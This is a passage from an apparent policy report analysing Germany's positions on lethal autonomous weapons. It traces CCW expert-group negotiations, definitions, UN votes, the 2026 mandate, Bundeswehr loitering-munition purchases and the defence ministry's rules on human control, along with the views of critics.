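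The second rule would restrict LAWS to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily and, unlike a tank, can become a civilian object again before the weapon strikes. Both rules go beyond existing IHL, and neither is in the German papers.

### The 2024 paper and the rolling text

Germany (2024) submitted a short paper of its own to the CCW parties' meeting that November. In it, Germany promised to keep working in the CCW for an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of weapons with autonomous functions, but did not define either group or choose a legal form. Germany wrote that any weapon should operate "within a framework of human control", and saw broad agreement among states on the substance, whatever words they used. SWP had urged the government in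 2019 to explain what it meant by human control. The 2022 paper largely did so, but "framework" in the 2024 paper could still mean that people set the limits and the machine makes the choices within them.

The following year Germany and ten other European states submitted a paper on the "human element", while the United States, the United Kingdom and nine other states submitted draft articles. No state sponsored both, according to the sponsor lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

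The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had a structure much like the two tiers, with prohibitions followed by measures of control. But the chair did not include a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons by that name. The prohibitions covered LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was to apply to other systems and uses.

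On 1 September 2026, during the final session, Germany's ambassador commented in detail on the draft, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Several comments concerned the definition. Germany wanted to keep the word "can" so that the definition would cover what a system is able to do. It would accept adding "with lethal force" if the text still covered uses that kill nobody.

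Germany's proposals on human control were more consequential. Ireland had suggested that people must keep the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Germany supported the sentence but wanted to delete the quoted words because they might imply constant oversight, which IHL does not require. But Ireland's text already said that constant direct control was not necessary. Ireland had added the words so that one decision before activation could not replace human judgement indefinitely, and without them it is less clear how long people must keep the capacity to act.

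Germany also agreed to drop a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own, arguing that a limit on the scale of the operation would cover it. Czechia gave the better reason that a defence against many incoming missiles may have to fire many times within seconds. Egypt had already objected to the cut, calling the limit one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify. Germany was stricter than Türkiye on changes to a weapon's targets or mission. It wanted a human to carry out or authorise any substantial change, whether or not the weapon was in operation, while Türkiye wanted this to apply only during operations.

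Germany had preferred the phrase "human judgment and control", but added that the content mattered more than the order. The United States favoured "control and human judgment" because it did not attach "human" directly to "control". When he presented the adopted report, In den Bosch used the wording the United States favoured. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the result was well below its expectations.

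### What counts as a LAWS since September 2026

The report's definition is much broader than the German one of 2018. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended.

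A system is a LAWS if the people behind the attack choose only a category of target, such as enemy tanks in general, and the machine finds the individual ones. It falls outside the definition if those people have determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway had earlier given the example of a convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road. The definition does not depend on whether the system can learn or is self-aware.

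Because the GGE's definition of LAWS now includes weapons that armies already use, a call to "ban LAWS" would cover those weapons too. The definition itself does not make any weapon illegal. Germany's aim makes sense only if it is limited to fully autonomous weapons, which the definition does not treat as a separate class.

The following three examples are this report's own, and no government has ruled on them. The first is an air-defence battery in automatic mode, which fires at incoming missiles while its crew watches. The second is a loitering munition that searches an approved area for an hour and attacks any military radar it finds. The third is a weapon that attacks whatever it detects, with no human-set limits on target, place or time.

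| Weapon | Germany's 2018 definition | Two tiers of 2022 | GGE definition of 2026 | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery | Not a LAWS | Second tier: legal under conditions | LAWS | Acceptable against missiles, with human control |
| Loitering munition | Not a LAWS | Second tier: legal under conditions | LAWS | Acceptable against military radars, with human control |
| Weapon without limits | Doubtful: it may not learn or be self-aware | First tier: banned, unless the launch order counts as a chain of command | LAWS | Banned |

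The air-defence battery causes little disagreement in practice, although France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) would have left automated systems out of the framework. Germany's 2018 definition could exclude the weapon without limits from the class that Germany wanted to outlaw if the weapon is a crude machine that cannot learn.

The German papers and the ICRC's position differ most in practice when the loitering munition's target type changes. If the army programs it to look for enemy soldiers instead of radars, it stays in the second tier of the two-tier approach, and Germany could use it provided it passed the legal review and met the limits on area and time and the other conditions. The ICRC would ban it outright. If the army programs it to attack trucks because enemy troops are using them that day, the ICRC would again forbid the attack, since a truck is not a military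 objective by nature. Under the German papers, the commander would have to judge whether the trucks were likely to still be carrying troops when the munition found them.

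## How Germany voted, what it signed and what it bought

### The 2021 Review Conference and the votes in New York

At their Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the CCW parties had to decide what the GGE should do next. A large group of states, many of them Latin American, wanted it to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct, and India and Russia also opposed treaty negotiations. Germany took a middle position with the outline it had written with France, which left room for a commitment short of a treaty. The parties gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and work out "possible measures", again by consensus.

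The week before the conference opened, the new German coalition had signed an agreement in which it promised to push actively for Ächtung. Annalena Baerbock had been foreign minister for five days when the conference began. Germany's conduct there probably reflects the previous government more than hers.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so votes there show more clearly what each state wants. The resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. States vote on them first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

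| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not against, very probably for |

The first two votes reveal little about Germany. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect their views, and in 2024 they arranged the New York consultations where in den Bosch spoke the following year. The United States voted for both. The 2026 draft went further and called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it and China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Germany did not vote against it and had no reason to abstain, since it was publicly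 asking for a binding treaty that autumn. Supporting the draft meant disagreeing with the United States but agreeing with more than 160 other states.

Germany was also among the more than 140 states that took part in Austria's conference in Vienna in April 2024. Austria ended the conference with a chair's summary that called for a legal instrument. Like Biontino's 2016 report, the summary was the chair's own text, and attending did not commit a government to anything.

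### The texts on responsible use

Germany has been more willing to sign political texts that cover military AI in general. In 2023 it endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The endorsing states say they will review whether new weapons are legal, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train their personnel and test systems throughout their service life. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not require states to give up any weapon.

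The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) have produced similar texts. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, ended with a declaration called "Pathways to Action". Members of parliament from the AfD asked which of its points Germany would turn into national laws or military regulations. The government replied in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that Germany had endorsed the declaration and was taking its contents into account in all relevant regulations, but it did not name any specific points.

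The Paris Declaration of February 2025, on human control in AI-enabled weapons, is more specific. The defence ministry cites it as a political commitment in its AI rules, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMVg, 2026). Germany has committed to developing and using military AI with "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of force, within a responsible chain of command. The same phrase appeared in the GGE's rolling text.

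The ministry also lists the international initiatives in which it considers Germany's part worth highlighting. They include the Political Declaration, REAIM, the Paris Declaration and two General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain. The list omits the separate resolutions on autonomous weapons, which Germany also voted for. This may simply be because the rules deal with AI as a whole, but it does suggest that defence officials mainly have the texts on responsible use in mind when they write rules for the Bundeswehr.

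### Ready to negotiate, from September 2025

In September 2025 Germany moved closer to the states that want a treaty. It was one of 39 CCW parties that signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which described the rolling text as a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The signatories said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW, and that any issue still open when the GGE's mandate ended should be settled there. France, which in 2018 had rejected any move to negotiate new law, also signed. Britain, Poland and the Baltic states did not sign.

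That November the group submitted nearly the same text as a working paper, now on behalf of 42 parties, again including Germany. The paper was carefully worded and called for negotiating "an instrument" without describing it as legally binding. The call to start negotiations was a real step, but Germany conceded little by joining it because the text to be negotiated followed its own two-tier approach.

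Brazil read out an updated version, which 47 countries supported, at the GGE's final session in 2026. These states said they "continue to consider" the text a basis for negotiations, and only four of them were expressing that view for the first time. Germany was therefore probably among the 47, though its signature in 2026 is less certain than the two from 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that have backed such statements since 2025. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the 128.

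All of them had endorsed versions of the text from before the last days of that session. *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026) reports that delegates then deleted, among other things, a requirement that a human check AI-generated targets. Germany joined the consensus on the weaker text, but its earlier signatures do not show that it considered that text good enough.

### The Seventh Review Conference

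Before the conference of November 2026, the German government publicly supported a legally binding treaty, according to a dpa report in Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026). The treaty would ban fully autonomous systems completely removed from human control and set conditions for other systems with autonomous functions. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, traces Berlin's support for a binding CCW protocol to 2024. Germany's position had changed considerably since 2017, when it proposed a political declaration.

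By then few people in Berlin can have expected such a treaty soon. On 6 November parliament's research service judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it (Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026)). A government can safely ask for something that others are sure to veto. The request still shows other delegations the government's position, but it is poor evidence of what the government would accept if a treaty were within reach.

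The parties had several competing proposals for the GGE's next mandate, which 日本時事新聞 set out side by side.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
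| Conference paper | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued mainly that a non-binding document is more flexible, because states can revise it as technology and military practice change and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied, in effect, that the discussion had gone on long enough and that negotiators could settle the remaining issues. The compromise in the conference paper, a protocol drafted by 2028, appears to be the one that Rohrbach credits to the Peruvian chair of the committee responsible for the subject.

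Germany did not join the seven. Together with Britain and France, it reportedly favoured negotiations that left the legal form open. According to the dpa report, the German delegation made clear during the week that it would accept less than a treaty to avoid blocking consensus. Almost 100 countries had called for negotiations on a binding ban. The United States opposed a mandate for such negotiations, and Britain, Israel and Belarus also had reservations.

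Russia also obstructed the conference by refusing to adopt the agenda and demanding tight limits on the right of the EU and other observers to speak, which blocked all formal talks. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they agreed on the mandate only after a night of negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that Russia always gets cast as the villain but that "some people are hiding behind Russia".

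Under the consensus rule, Germany could not have obtained a treaty mandate by insisting on one. It could only have blocked the weaker mandate, which would have left the GGE with none. Austria and the other six states also let the weaker mandate pass in the end. But Germany gave up bargaining power by announcing its flexibility during the talks, because this gave its opponents less reason to move. Nobody can know whether a firmer stance would have changed the American position, but it seems unlikely.

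### What the experts now have to do

Under the 2023 mandate, the GGE collected elements for an instrument. It must now write the instrument, building on the elements of September 2026, which the conference endorsed. The text is to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The experts will examine how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether they need to codify the law or develop it further.

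Under the decision, the experts are to recommend a legal nature and form for the text in their 2028 report, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The experts will meet for ten days a year. In 2027 they will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The parties also created one new full-time post in the convention's small support unit to handle the work.

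*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. Drafting a whole instrument goes further than listing its elements, and the experts have explicit instructions to address the legal form for the first time. But they must also agree by consensus on what form to recommend, so a government that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a treaty recommendation in 2028. Germany will then have to show whether it requires a binding text or only prefers one.

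### Loitering munitions and the combat aircraft

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag approved an initial 540 million euros for loitering munitions from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. The weapons are mainly for the German brigade in Lithuania, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement from Helsing and Stark Defence* (2026). The defence ministry had planned for much more. IMI (2026), an anti-militarist research group, put the two contracts at 4.3 billion euros in total and noted that the Bundeswehr had never before planned to buy drones specifically for attack.

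Parliament limited each contract to one billion euros, and the ministry needs further approval to order more (Security.Table, *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026). By April the government was planning to buy loitering munitions from Rheinmetall as well, for up to 2.4 billion euros (Table.Media, *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones*, 2026).

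These sums show that Germany considers such weapons important and expects to need many of them, but not how autonomously the weapons will operate. Under the GGE's definition, a munition is a LAWS if its software finds the individual targets, but not if a soldier has picked them out. This may depend on a software setting or an order, which a budget committee's decision does not reveal.

The Future Combat Air System, a joint project of Germany, France and Spain, raises the same issue on a larger scale. Its planners want a crewed fighter to fly with uncrewed aircraft that share data with it. By early 2026, a dispute between the manufacturers Dassault and Airbus had put the joint fighter in doubt. The difficulties are about money, leadership and the partners' different military needs, so a delay or cancellation would not show restraint over autonomy. Armed forces remain interested in the uncrewed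 aircraft whether or not the fighter is built.

### The defence ministry's rules on human control

The ministry's AI rules took effect on 9 April 2026. According to Fersen, they were classified at first, and a public version appeared only on 13 August, less than three weeks before the GGE's final session. They distinguish human control from human interaction, which German ministers have rarely done so plainly. Under the rules, people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. In air combat or at sea, far from civilians, less interaction may be necessary than in a city.

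This helps to explain why Germany asked in Geneva that September to delete words that might have implied constant oversight. The request matched rules already in force in Germany. The ministry's text does not limit the exception to defence against incoming missiles, where the need for speed is the obvious reason for it, or to targets that are machines.

The ministry relies on conditions that it says Germany and France share, rather than on interaction. These conditions include training, testing, legal review and a precisely defined mission, and they largely match the second tier of the seven-state paper of 2022.

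The ministry's list omits two conditions from that paper: that people approve any substantial change to the mission, and that they can deactivate the weapon. The ministry presents the list as incomplete, so it may not have dropped them. But Germany's ambassador argued for the first condition in Geneva on 1 September, and one would expect the Bundeswehr's own rules to mention it.

More surprisingly, a footnote defines LAWS, and the ministry says it agreed the definition with the Foreign Office. Under this definition, a LAWS is a weapon intended primarily to use lethal force "allein gegen Personen" (solely against persons). It must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. Learning was part of Germany's 2018 definition, was missing from the joint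 papers of 2021 and 2022, and returned in 2026.

Five months after these rules took effect, Germany joined the consensus on the GGE's definition, which requires none of this. A munition that hunts for tanks by itself therefore meets the GGE's definition of a LAWS but not the ministry's, because it isn't meant solely for use against people and probably doesn't learn from its attacks. Under the ministry's definition, German officials could truthfully tell parliament that the Bundeswehr has no LAWS while it owned weapons that most delegations in Geneva would call LAWS.

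### What Germany's proposals would restrict

None of the loitering munitions on order appears to fall under Germany's proposed ban. Soldiers launch them within a chain of command and set the terms of their mission, so they are not completely outside human control. When the munitions select targets themselves, the second tier of the German proposals would apply, and it would require roughly what the Bundeswehr's own rules already do. The same would be true of uncrewed combat aircraft under a human commander.

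A treaty based on Germany's proposals would thus change little for the Bundeswehr in the near future. Berlin may have designed the proposals around weapons it wanted to keep, or it may equally have decided first which limits were right and then applied them at home. A binding treaty would, however, prevent a future defence minister from relaxing the rules alone and require other states to adopt similar ones. The ICRC's proposals would affect Germany sooner, since they would forbid it to program any of these munitions to search for soldiers.

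The purchases are consistent with the votes if Ächtung ("outlawing") applies only to weapons "completely" beyond human control, as the 2021 coalition wrote. They would contradict a promise to keep a human decision behind each individual attack, but Germany's negotiators have never offered one. Many people probably understand "killer robots" to mean any weapons that attack without such a decision.

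### The critics and the government's answers

Fersen, writing for a German political blog, asks which existing or planned device would meet every part of the ministry's definition. The government would find it hard to name one. He also objects to the conditions for human control, because someone who sets a framework for a mission decides on categories of target and no longer on the individual person whom the machine finds and attacks. A defender could answer that artillery crews have long fired at areas without seeing who is in them, but an artillery shell does not select which person to attack.

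Experts disagree about the rules as well. Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, of the Bundeswehr university in Munich, praised them in a July 2026 article, "Bye bye, human in the loop". Christoph Marischka of IMI replied that the document contained no guardrails or clear restrictions. He also argued that such wording is extremely rare in the literature and that in German it comes almost entirely from one of the two academics who praised it. That is a good reason not to treat the rules as settled expert opinion, though it does not show that they are wrong. As for guardrails, the rules do oblige commanders to set limits, but let them decide how wide those limits are.

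Campaigners were angriest about the November mandate. Thomas Küchenmeister, who speaks for Stop Killer Robots in Germany, called it "wachsweich" (soft as wax) and saw no ambition in it to ban autonomous weapons soon. He added that human control hardly exists when soldiers have only seconds to check whether an action proposed by AI complies with IHL (Pforzheimer-Zeitung). Rohrbach, who works on arms control for Amnesty International in Germany, also said that people tend to trust automated systems too much, especially under time pressure. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) warned that civilians would remain exposed to fast-developing weapons if states did not act decisively.

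This criticism also applies to weapons that are not fully autonomous. If a soldier formally approves every strike but has no time to judge it, the weapon meets the German proposals as written but is not under meaningful control. The defence ministry partly recognises this danger. Its rules require staff who can check whether an AI system's suggestions are plausible, but they set no minimum time for the check.

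The AfD criticised the government from the opposite side of the debate. In its 2026 questions, it accused the government of wanting to lead on ethical standards while trying to keep up with Russian and Chinese weapons, and it worried that human control would make German defences too slow against drone swarms. It also asked how Germany could call for bans in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for the same systems.

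The defence ministry replied for the government, whereas the Foreign Office had answered the Greens in 2018. The ministry distinguished between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. Germany rejects only the last category and wants it banned internationally, with rules for systems that have autonomous functions. The ministry called AI-supported loitering munitions essential to credible deterrence. It said there was no risk that human control would weaken defences against swarms, because the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement.

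That answer avoids the problem that following the rules may take time. The government also did not commit itself on who would be responsible under international law if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians. It said this could only be decided case by case, although Germany had accepted in Geneva that responsibility always remains with humans. The government relied on the "close working relationship" between the responsible units for consistency between Geneva and NATO.
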